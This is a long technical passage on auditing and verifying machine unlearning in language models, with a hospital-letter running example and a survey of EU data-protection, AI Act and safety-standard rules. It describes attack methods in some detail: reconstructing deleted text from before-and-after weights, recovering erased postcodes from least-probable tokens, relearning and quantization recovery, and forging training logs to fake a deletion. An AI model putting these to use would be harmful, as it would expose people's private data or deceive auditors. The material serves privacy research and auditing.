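On BookMIA, the usual test would have wrongly indicated that retraining failed to delete the texts. BookMIA's creators chose its two groups of books to study what models saw in pre-training, so the groups differ in more than their use in fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison passages with unused ones from the same pool as the deleted passages, the AUC for Qwen moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change only after seeing the problem, and only for one of the two models.

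A hospital would make the same mistake if it compared Keller's letter with letters from another hospital. A model retrained on the remaining 9,999 letters would still have learned how this hospital's doctors write, so it would predict her letter better than the other hospital's letters. On BookMIA, checking the comparison on the base model would not have revealed the problem, because the AUC before fine-tuning was 0.460, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

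Gulati and Wunder therefore propose a reference gate, under which an auditor may use a comparison to judge other methods only if retrained models score between 0.45 and 0.55 on it. The ArxivMIA collection passed, and they used it with the Llama model to test gradient ascent combined with training on retained texts, a similar version of NPO, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original on retained texts and differ from it on deleted ones.

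An unlearned model had to meet three conditions to pass. Its AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. Its loss on the deleted texts had to move at least half as far as retraining would move it, while its loss on retained texts stayed nearly the same. Its perplexity on retained and unrelated texts could rise by at most 10%. Retraining met all three conditions in every run, and no tested setting of the three approximate methods did. Four settings of gradient ascent had an average AUC within the range, but they ruined the model, raising perplexity on retained texts by a factor of between 13 and 49 million.

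The experiment covers small models, adapters and at most 100 unlearning updates, so other settings might pass. The thresholds are also practical choices without a statistical derivation. The reference gate needs a few retrained models, but an auditor can train these once to validate the comparison rather than for every deletion request.

### Planting examples that a model can't guess

Even with a fair comparison, an audit can miss a failed deletion if it tests the wrong records. Models often predict an unseen text about as well as one they trained on, especially when many texts are similar. A test on such texts finds little difference between seen and unseen ones even before the deletion. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem with an audit called U-LiRA+, described in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, which was presented at the machine learning conference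 ICML in 2025.

They fine-tuned two models with 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters to classify comments by the writer's age group or income. For the audit, they gave some comments the wrong label, which a model will hardly produce unless it has trained on that very example. The audit then has three steps:

1. The auditor adds half of the mislabelled comments to the training data, trains the model and unlearns them. The other half stays out.
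2. For each mislabelled comment, the auditor trains a series of further models. Some learn and then unlearn the comment, and others never see it. The auditor records how strongly each model favours the wrong label.
3. The auditor fits a normal distribution to each of the two groups of scores and checks which one better matches the score of the audited model.

An earlier audit with ordinary comments suggested that gradient ascent had worked on one model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the audit's true-positive rate fell from 21.0% before unlearning to 1.6% afterwards. But U-LiRA+ still detected 17.2% of the unlearned comments. The four approximate methods generally left many of the traces that retraining removed.

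A true-positive rate of 17.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would imply an ε of at least 5.1 if both were exact. The measured rates alone don't establish this bound, because showing with confidence that a false-positive rate is as low as 0.1% requires testing about 3,700 unseen examples without a false alarm.

The hospital could adapt the idea by adding letters about invented patients with random file numbers. It would have to add them before training, and the audit would show how well the procedure deletes unusually memorable letters, not whether it deleted Keller's own letter. Testing memorable letters is sensible because a certificate has to hold for every possible forget set. But Du and colleagues tested only classifiers, since they considered membership inference for text generation too poorly defined for a fair audit.

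### Comparing the model before and after

An auditor who also has the old model can find deletions far more easily. Deleting a text lowers the probability the model gives it and barely changes the probability of most other texts, so the auditor can use these changes to identify what the hospital deleted. For retrained models, Gulati and Wunder ranked the training texts by how much their loss had changed. This ranking separated deleted texts from retained ones with an AUC above 0.99 for every combination of model and collection.

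A test with a high AUC can still produce many false positives when deletions are rare. If a test catches 90% of deleted texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and there are 100 retained texts for each deleted one, only 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47% of the flagged texts were actually deleted. For their two best tests, Gulati and Wunder project that this share would be between 37% and 79%.

An attacker can use the same comparison. Du and colleagues assumed an attacker who had queried both versions of the model and seen only a score for each text. In a test with 64 audited texts, this attacker could identify about 28 deleted texts after exact retraining while making one wrong guess, compared with at most about 22 after an approximate method. Thorough deletion may be easier to spot because it changes the scores more.

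An attacker who has the model's parameters from before and after unlearning can even reconstruct the deleted text. One step of gradient ascent adds a multiple of the deleted text's gradient to the parameters, so subtracting one version from the other gives the direction of that gradient. The attacker starts with random numbers in place of the words and calculates how unlearning this candidate would change the model. An optimizer adjusts the candidate until the calculated change points in the same direction as the real one, and the attacker then converts the result back into words. When Du and colleagues deleted one of 1,000 training texts, the attack recovered 66–82% of its words from the Pythia model and 15–47% from OPT. The attacker has to know which unlearning method the operator used. This experiment did not include retraining, but Wu and colleagues also extracted deleted text by comparing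 versions from before and after exact deletion.

Keller is therefore safest if nobody outside the hospital ever had the old version and the hospital destroys its own copy, but then an auditor can't compare the two versions either.

### A signal trained into the model

Tiwary and colleagues want providers to be able to show users evidence of a deletion, a property they call auditability. For each text, the provider calculates

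G = average over tokens of (log p₀ − log pᵤ)

where p₀ is a token's probability under the original model and pᵤ its probability under the unlearned one. A deletion is auditable if G is clearly higher for deleted texts than for retained ones.

Of eleven unlearning methods compared on TOFU, eight were auditable, but none of those eight also forgot thoroughly, kept its other knowledge and hid the deletion from outsiders. NPO and two other methods failed only because they lost too much of the knowledge they were meant to keep. DPO, which trains the model to say it doesn't know, failed only because its refusals revealed which topics had been deleted.

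For methods that leave no clear signal, Tiwary and colleagues add one with a further round of training called GapWiden. It penalizes every deleted text whose G is below 6, and any change in the probabilities of retained texts. A G of 6 means the tokens have become about 400 times less probable on average (geometric mean). On TOFU, GapWiden made every method it was applied to auditable, but it also made deleted topics easier for outsiders to recognize. For gradient ascent, the distance between an attacker's AUC and 0.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.30.

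GapVeil is meant to hide the signal from users by rejecting drafts with a high G. After each rejection, the original model writes a new draft without the content words of the rejected one. After three redrafts, the system releases the draft with the lowest G, even if it is still too high. With GapVeil, the attacker's distance from 0.5 fell to between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods. On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score for retained knowledge improved from 0.63 to 0.96 for the largest forget set. On the news articles in MUSE, that score fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because deleted and retained articles share much of their vocabulary.

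A high G is doubtful evidence of deletion. GapWiden trains directly on the quantity the provider later presents, so a high value shows mainly that this training worked. The hospital could produce the same value for a letter the model had never seen. G also measures the distance from the original model rather than from a retrained one, and making a text 400 times less probable may go well beyond what retraining would do. The provider also picks whichever of four versions of the statistic best separates deleted from retained texts, and makes that choice using the same texts it then reports on.

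With GapVeil, the evidence of deletion comes from the unlearned model, but that model only checks drafts. The original model, which still contains the deleted data, writes every answer. The check can also miss a deleted fact when it is reworded. In one published example, the original model says that an author's books are key resources in several academic courses. With GapWiden and GapVeil, the system answers that her works are widely used as textbooks in institutions around the world.

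If Keller could trust the hospital's calculation, a high G for her letter would show that the hospital had changed a model in response to her request. She would still need to know whether that model is the one answering the questions. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains the parameters could use this signal to extract the deleted data, so the method is unsuitable for openly released models.

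### Proving that the procedure ran

A provider could instead try to prove what it did by giving an auditor a log of training without Keller's letter. The auditor can check the log by repeating some of the steps. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a log can be forged. Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a small batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest provider could therefore keep the old model and present a log in which other records replace the letter. Auditors have to tolerate small deviations because hardware differs, and Thudi and colleagues forged logs for standard models and datasets with only a small error per step. Requiring a bit-for-bit match, as in Abdullah X's replay system, leaves much less room for forgery but doesn't rule it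 out in principle.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a provider can't use a model's parameters or training log to prove that a record is absent. An auditor can check only that the provider ran a particular procedure, and that procedure has to guarantee the deletion.

Zero-knowledge proofs can support such a claim. They show cryptographically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the data involved. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the data and the model without disclosing them. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends proofs of training by giving each record a bit that switches its contribution to the gradient on or off, so the provider can prove that it trained with Keller's bit set to zero. The paper also proposes defences against forged training histories. *ZK-APEX*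 (2025) covers personalized models that customers keep on their own devices. The provider publishes the agreed edit, and the customer's device applies it and proves that it did so without revealing the model.

The value of such a proof depends on the procedure. Proof that the provider ran SISA or full retraining also establishes that the record's influence is gone, because these procedures provably remove it. If the provider ran NPO instead, the proof shows only that it did so, and the model may still leak the record. Whatever the procedure, the proof can't show that the hospital found every copy of Keller's letter before it fixed the data.

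Other forms of verification are easier to fool. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) considers a provider who controls the whole training process and can alter data and logs or fine-tune the final model to pass the expected checks. Some schemes let users plant a hidden marker in their data and later test whether the model still reacts to it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a dishonest provider could cheat these schemes too. An auditor can make cheating harder by keeping the test questions secret and sending them to the system that patients and staff use.

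A valid proof about the new model doesn't show that the old one has been deleted. *ZK-APEX* doesn't cover the physical deletion of earlier parameters and notes that secure deletion often requires trusted hardware. The hospital could prove that it retrained without Keller's letter and still have the previous model on a backup drive.

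## Leakage under fine-tuning, compression and access to the model's internals

The audits above examine a model right after a deletion, but few models stay unchanged. The hospital may fine-tune its model again on next year's letters, compress it to run on a cheaper server or give a copy to a partner clinic. Anyone with a copy can also change the model to bring deleted material back, or read the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

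### Which guarantees carry over

An (ε, δ)-certificate survives all of these changes thanks to a property called post-processing. Let M be the unlearned model, M′ the reference model and h any later step, such as fine-tuning on public textbooks. The result h(M) lands in a set S exactly when M belongs to the set of models that h turns into members of S. The certificate holds for every set of models, including this one, so

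Pr[h(M) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[h(M′) ∈ S] + δ

As *The Unseen Threat* notes, this also holds if h is randomized. Suppose a retrained model would reveal Anna Keller's diagnosis with probability 1% after some fine-tuning. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model would reveal it with probability at most 2.7% after the same fine-tuning, averaged over runs of the deletion procedure.

This is a proven limit on recovery by fine-tuning, and it holds for any number of training steps. But h must be the same for both models, so it can't use the model from before the deletion. If an attacker fine-tunes on some of the deleted letters, the resulting model should be compared with a retrained model fine-tuned on the same letters. The attacker's model contains those letters again, but the certificate still limits what that model reveals about the other deleted letters.

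For language models, exact deletion provides this limit with ε = δ = 0, and differentially private training provides it with the ε of the training run. After any fine-tuning of VaultGemma, the probability of an outcome is at most about 7.4 times what it would be if one particular sequence had been missing from the training data, plus δ. NPO, RMU and similar edits have no certificate that could extend to the fine-tuned model.

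A bound from sampled answers applies only to the model, prompt and decoding settings that were tested. If the hospital compresses its model after 1,024 clean answers, the compressed model may have a different leak probability, which the earlier test doesn't bound. The hospital can test each version it plans to use, but not versions that other people will make later. If three versions each give 1,024 clean answers, the upper limit on each one's leak probability is 0.40% at a joint confidence of 95%, compared with 0.29% for a single version.

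| Guarantee | After later training or compression without the forget set | With a new wording | Against someone who reads the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deletion | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| (ε, δ)-certificate or differential privacy | Holds with the same ε and δ | Holds | Holds |
| Sampling bound for one prompt | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Doesn't apply |
| Calibrated verifier | Needs a new calibration | Holds only on average over the calibrated mix of questions | Doesn't apply |

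### Fine-tuning an unlearned model

To test an edit that has no certificate, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether forgotten answers return, a process called relearning. If they fine-tune on the deleted text itself, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned the text again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem with a design that *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model unlearns two groups of facts that reveal as little as possible about each other, the attacker fine-tunes on one group, and the test covers only the other. Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for the leading methods of the time.

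Fine-tuning on unrelated material gives even clearer evidence. *Unlearning That Lasts* tried to make Llama 3.2 3B forget the answers to 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials. It counted an answer as remembered if the model gave it in response to any of many rewordings of the question. It then fine-tuned the model on either 200 general knowledge questions or 400 questions about subjects related to the forgotten topics. The table shows the share of the 100 answers that the model remembered, which was 76% before unlearning.

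| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated fine-tuning | After related fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Fine-tuning on general knowledge questions can't have taught the model who was executed in Salem, so the information must still have been in the parameters after unlearning with GradDiff and KL-Div. KL-Div trains the model to refuse, and once fine-tuning removed the refusal, the model could still give many of the answers.

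JensUn, the study's own method, also trains the model to refuse, with the phrase "No idea". It uses a different measure of distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit and produces only small updates at first, so training can run longer without ruining the model. Most answers did not return after fine-tuning, which suggests that JensUn does more than add a refusal. But doubling the number of unlearning steps alone made the difference between 23% and 3% in the last column, and an operator who doesn't know the future attack can't tell how many steps are enough.

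In a harder test, the attacker had the questions and answers for two of the five topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps of relearning, 13% after 600 and 15% after 1,000. The 15% is nine correct answers out of 60, so with 95% confidence the underlying rate could be as high as about 25%. Accuracy was still rising when the test ended.

Xiao and colleagues have an explanation for why relearning often works so quickly. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and calculated their principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less along the minor directions. For a direction with variance σ², they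 derive that T steps of relearning reverse a share of roughly

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where c is a positive constant. By this formula, an attack that reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction reverses only 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The formula is not a proven limit on recovery. With 100 times as many steps, the minor direction would also reach 90%. Xiao and colleagues argue that the attacker's updates along minor directions tend to cancel out, but the formula doesn't imply this. The derivation treats the model as nearly linear in its parameters and assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. The formula also describes activations, and a small change in activations could be enough to bring back an answer.

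Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the parameter updates. The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions after unlearning and then after relearning on other questions. Random guessing would score about 25%, and the original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biosecurity.

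| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

With CIR and MCU combined, the attacker did little better than guessing on biosecurity, and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. Most of the protection came from CIR, since MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by less than four points. MCU's effect also depends on how many directions the operator removes. With only two removed on biosecurity, accuracy after relearning was 36.7%, which is weaker protection than CIR alone gave.

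A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning each unlearned model either on the forget set or on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. NPO and related methods generally held up better against fine-tuning on the forget set, while RMU held up better than NPO against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. But in one published example, the NPO model answered a biosecurity question with a repeated meaningless string. Fan and colleagues suggest that such damage explains why these models also resist adversarial prompts. Their relearning test used the forget set, so it can't distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge the model learned again.

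### Compression

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values. If these values are 0.01 apart and unlearning changed a parameter from 0.031 to 0.033, both round to 0.03 and the edit is lost. An operator can therefore undo a deletion by accident, without any training data.

Fan and colleagues found this effect in one of two tests with NPO. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, the score for knowledge the model was meant to forget was 2.1 at full precision and at 8 bits, but 30.3 at 4 bits. The score for retained knowledge fell from 55.3 to 48.8 at 4 bits, so the first increase reflects recovered information, not a general improvement. On WMDP, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 28% at every precision.

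For RMU on the same books, compression to 4 bits mostly damaged the model rather than improving its forgetting. The score for forgotten knowledge fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but the score for retained knowledge also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. JensUn's forget accuracy was 0% at both 8 and 4 bits.

### New wordings and altered inputs

A user can often get around an edit without changing the model. *Unlearning That Lasts* made Phi-3 Mini forget ten famous people and tested it with questions in the benchmark's standard wording. It then tried nine paraphrases, with and without other questions and answers as examples, and counted a fact as remembered if any attempt succeeded. The share of remembered facts rose from 0% to 22% for GradDiff and from 24% to 50% for NPO. The original model also improved, from 61% to 79%, so part of the increase comes from asking more often. But the parameters were the same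 in both tests, so GradDiff's 0% was clearly misleading. The model still contained facts that the edit had hidden only under the standard wording.

*The Unseen Threat* covers a similar problem in image classifiers. The researchers made tiny changes to forgotten images and looked for altered copies that the unlearned model still classified correctly but a retrained model did not. They found this pattern, which they call residual knowledge, for more than 7% of forgotten images on CIFAR-10. The paper also proves, for an idealized set of inputs, that an unlearned and a retrained model can disagree near a forgotten image even when the unlearned model has a valid (ε, δ)-certificate.

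This doesn't contradict post-processing, because a certificate compares distributions of models, not individual models. Two models retrained with different random seeds also disagree on some inputs, although neither has seen the deleted image. Disagreement is therefore evidence of surviving information only if unlearned models recognize altered copies more often than retrained models typically do. The paper's remedy penalizes the model for recognizing such copies. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model misclassified 14.6% of the forgotten images and a retrained model misclassified 9.5%, so the remedy appears to make the model forget more than retraining would.

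### Reading probabilities and hidden states

A partner clinic with its own copy of the model can see the probability of every token, including those the model would almost never choose. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested what this access reveals. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model until it reproduced every detail. Then they made the model unlearn one kind of detail for up to 20 people. The auditor knew the question and the format of the answer, for instance that Canadian postcodes alternate between letters and digits.

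After a version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, and by the usual measure it had forgotten all of them. But gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's probability ranking. By taking the least probable character at each position, Hu and colleagues recovered 97% of the characters in the postcodes. The test covered only five people, but the same procedure gave results near chance on a retrained model.

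Another model had learned to reply that it didn't know, but only this refusal hid the information. When the auditor restricted the output to characters that fit the format, measured forgetting fell from 82% to 3% for birth years and from 85% to 10% for blood types. NPO was more resistant, although a wider search among probable postcodes still produced guesses closer to the right ones than random guessing did.

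Information can also remain in a model without affecting its token probabilities. The model converts its last hidden state, a long list of numbers, into logits, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If moving the hidden state in some direction shifts all logits equally, information stored along that direction does not affect the model's answers.

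Reisizadeh and colleagues prove this. Let V be the variance that a secret causes along such a direction, and κ the most that a unit step in that direction can change any logit, apart from a shift common to all logits. The next token then contains at most κ² · V of information about the secret, but the lower bound on the information in the hidden state doesn't depend on κ. The proof assumes normally distributed noise along the direction, but it shows more generally that a limit on what a model's answers reveal, however strict, doesn't limit what its hidden states contain.

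To look for such information, they trained a small decoder at each layer on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. On all three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP), the decoders recovered substantial information that did not appear in the models' own answers. For example, when asked what year a television presenter hosted Elton John's stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder on one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005. Some of the decoders' correct answers may be guesses or inferences from their training questions. Finding out how many would require running the same test on a model retrained without the forget data.

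Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose PARS, which trains the model against these decoders. On the news articles in MUSE, they fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten text and measured how closely the models reproduced it. PARS scored 26.8, compared with 41.3 for a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning. That is 35% lower, although the paper's text gives 61%. The score probably includes articles that the fine-tuning had just retaught, since GradDiff reached 73.2 and the original model only 56.3. On TOFU, PARS and ordinary NPO scored the same after relearning.

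In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) measure how much a model's hidden states reveal about whether a text belonged to the forget set. They split this information into the part that unlearning removed and the part that the original and unlearned models share, which is their measure of residual knowledge. To estimate the shared part, they train one simple classifier on each model's hidden states and require the two classifiers to agree. For Llama 8B on TOFU, the estimate was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 for a retrained model.

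If the groups are the same size and errors are spread evenly between them, 0.41 bits corresponds to a classifier that is right about 86% of the time, 0.08 bits to 66% and 0.002 bits to 53%. Models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack by fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 across the three model families tested.

Goel and colleagues suggest that a value close to zero could serve as a certificate, but acknowledge that their method provides no certified guarantee. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value may only mean that the classifiers missed something. It also concerns membership in the forget set, not the content of the text. For example, RMU had the lowest residual knowledge of the five approximate methods, yet in repeated-query tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, an RMU model leaked more than the original model.

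## What laws and safety standards ask of a deployed model

How much leakage is tolerable depends partly on the law. When Anna Keller asks for erasure, the hospital must comply with data protection law, and if its model takes on clinical tasks, product safety law may apply too. Developers of the most capable models also follow safety frameworks that they have largely written themselves. Very few of these rules set a permitted failure rate. Most prescribe a process or leave the decision to someone's judgment, and the best-known standard with precise rates covers control systems such as emergency shutdowns, not privacy.

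### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) lets a person require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay if one of six grounds applies. Keller could, for example, withdraw her consent, if the hospital relied on it, or show that the hospital used her letter unlawfully. One exception covers data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation. Hospitals usually have to keep medical records for years, so Keller probably can't have the letter removed from her file. But that obligation hardly extends to training a chatbot, so the hospital may have to remove the letter from the model even while keeping it in her file.

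The only number in these provisions is the deadline in Article 12, which gives the hospital one month to tell Keller what it has done, and up to two more if the requests are complex or numerous. Article 19 requires the hospital to notify everyone who received the data of the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Those recipients could include a partner clinic with a copy of the model.

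Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't mention models, so it applies to a model only if the model's parameters contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how the EU's national data protection authorities should decide this, but they still judge each case individually.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods cover all the means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

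Whether a risk is "insignificant" is a matter of judgment, with no fixed numerical threshold. The EDPB takes the word from a 2016 ruling on IP addresses, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a risk insignificant if identifying someone would be illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour. A leak rate of one in 10,000 answers may therefore be too high if a user can easily ask 10,000 times.

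The other parts of the test are more definite, and some guarantees are not sufficient evidence under them. The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person, so a marginal guarantee isn't enough. The authorities also have to consider direct access to the model, while a verifier that checks answers, or a bound from sampled answers, addresses only the risk from queries. The EDPB accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one, but the hospital also has to consider unintended disclosure, such as theft of the parameters.

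The test also considers everything the model leaks, not just what it leaks more than a retrained model would. The EDPB counts personal data inferred from the model, even if the inference is wrong. So exact deletion isn't enough if the model can still infer Keller's diagnosis from her husband's letter.

Anonymity and erasure are also different goals. Removing one letter doesn't make a model anonymous if it still leaks some of the other 9,999. If the model isn't anonymous, Keller's right to erasure covers it, but the opinion has no separate test for whether one person's data are gone. Differentially private training fits the anonymity test better than unlearning does, because it protects everyone in the data and not only those who request erasure. The EDPB names it as a technique that authorities should look for.

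A model designed to answer questions about specific people from its training data can never count as anonymous under the opinion. This would apply to an assistant the hospital built to recall patients' histories, but not necessarily to one that drafts letters.

The EDPB takes much the same view of evidence as researchers who audit unlearning, which is that passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. Authorities should look at how much, how often and how well the hospital tested. Ideally, the hospital's file also contains its threat model, a theoretical analysis of the model's resistance and measurements of how likely re-identification is. A proven ε belongs in this file, although no single item is conclusive. The burden of proof is on the hospital, so if an authority can't confirm that the measures were effective, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate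 compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data.

### What regulators have accepted and ordered

France's data protection authority, CNIL, recommends in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that an organisation which still has the training data consider retraining the model whenever this is not disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm disclosing them would do. The organisation may collect requests and retrain periodically, within the GDPR's deadline of one to three months.

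By this standard, the hospital would find it hard to refuse, because an HIV diagnosis is highly sensitive and fine-tuning on 10,000 letters takes little compute compared with pre-training. Being allowed to handle requests in batches also makes SISA less attractive, since SISA saves little retraining when many scattered deletions arrive together. For the developer of a large general-purpose model, weighing the same factors could easily favor refusal.

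CNIL also recommends testing a generative model with a carefully chosen list of prompts to find out what it has memorized about someone. If the organization can neither find memorized data nor rule it out, it should tell the person that memorization remains possible. Disclosing this uncertainty is more honest than reporting most benchmark scores, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by four Canadian authorities into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. OpenAI told them that removing specific personal information from a trained model was not currently feasible. Instead, it blocks the information in ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training data, provided it can verify that the information belongs to the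 person requesting removal.

The authorities found that OpenAI had failed to give people an adequate way to access, correct and delete their information. But they did not require it to unlearn anything, and the commitments they obtained include no maximum leak rate. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved, partly because OpenAI had retired both models and now masks many personal details before training. The authorities in Alberta and British Columbia were stricter, concluding that OpenAI's models still rest on scraped data for which the company has no valid consent, a problem that filtering the models' answers cannot fix.

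Retiring a model deletes data only if its successor doesn't inherit that data. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarize a July 2025 discussion between technical experts and data protection regulators. One expert expected developers to update existing base models more often, and train new ones from scratch less often, as model families mature. People could then wait a long time if their deletion requests were handled at the next full retraining. The experts also warned against using the wrong tool for a policy goal, such as blocking answers when the objection is to the training itself.

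Some authorities have gone further and required the deletion of whole models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos, and the photos of users who had closed their accounts. EU authorities have similar powers. *What Happens If an AI Model Is Developed With Unlawfully Processed* (Kagan, 2024) lists remedies for unlawful training that range from a fine to deletion of the model. Deleting the model makes the question of remaining leakage largely irrelevant.

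### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems classified as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against confidentiality attacks, a term that plausibly includes attempts to extract training data. The article sets no threshold, but it requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

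Article 9 of the Act comes closer to a numerical requirement. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. They can choose the thresholds themselves, but have to be able to defend them as appropriate to the system's purpose.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that should spell them out were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

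| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market on the relevant date falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Retraining a model with one letter removed from its training data hardly changes its design, but adding a verifier that rewrites answers might change it significantly.

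An assistant that only drafts discharge letters is probably not high-risk under either heading. If it also suggested diagnoses or treatments, it would usually count as a medical device.

### Medical devices

Medical-device law regulates risk without setting a permitted failure rate. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. Under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer decides in advance which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer then estimates the probability and severity of each harm, reduces the risks that are too high and keeps collecting evidence after the device goes on sale.

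Each deletion also changes the device, because a model retrained without Keller's letter has new parameters. The manufacturer then has to check that it still works for everyone else. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalized in December 2024, manufacturers can get a plan for future changes authorized in advance, including the tests that each change must pass. Such a plan could include periodic retraining for deletion requests. An edit like NPO would be harder to justify than retraining because it can damage unrelated abilities.

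### Failure rates in engineering

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical limits on dangerous failures. It assigns each safety function, such as closing a valve when tank pressure gets too high, one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The first range in the table is an hourly failure rate, for functions that run continuously or have to act more than once a year. The second is for functions that have to act less often. The last column shows how long a single system would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the upper end of the hourly range.

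| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 34,200 years |

A verifier in a busy chatbot acts many times a day, so the hourly rates would be relevant. But the comparison is only an analogy, because the standard concerns physical injury and damage to health, not disclosure of a diagnosis. Its rates also describe failures under expected operating conditions, while an attacker looks for conditions that make a model fail.

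Even for ordinary software, IEC 61508 relies mainly on rules for the development process. Engineers can measure how quickly hardware wears out, but software faults are design errors present from the start. The standard therefore prescribes stricter methods of specification, programming and testing at higher safety integrity levels, instead of requiring developers to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

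### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

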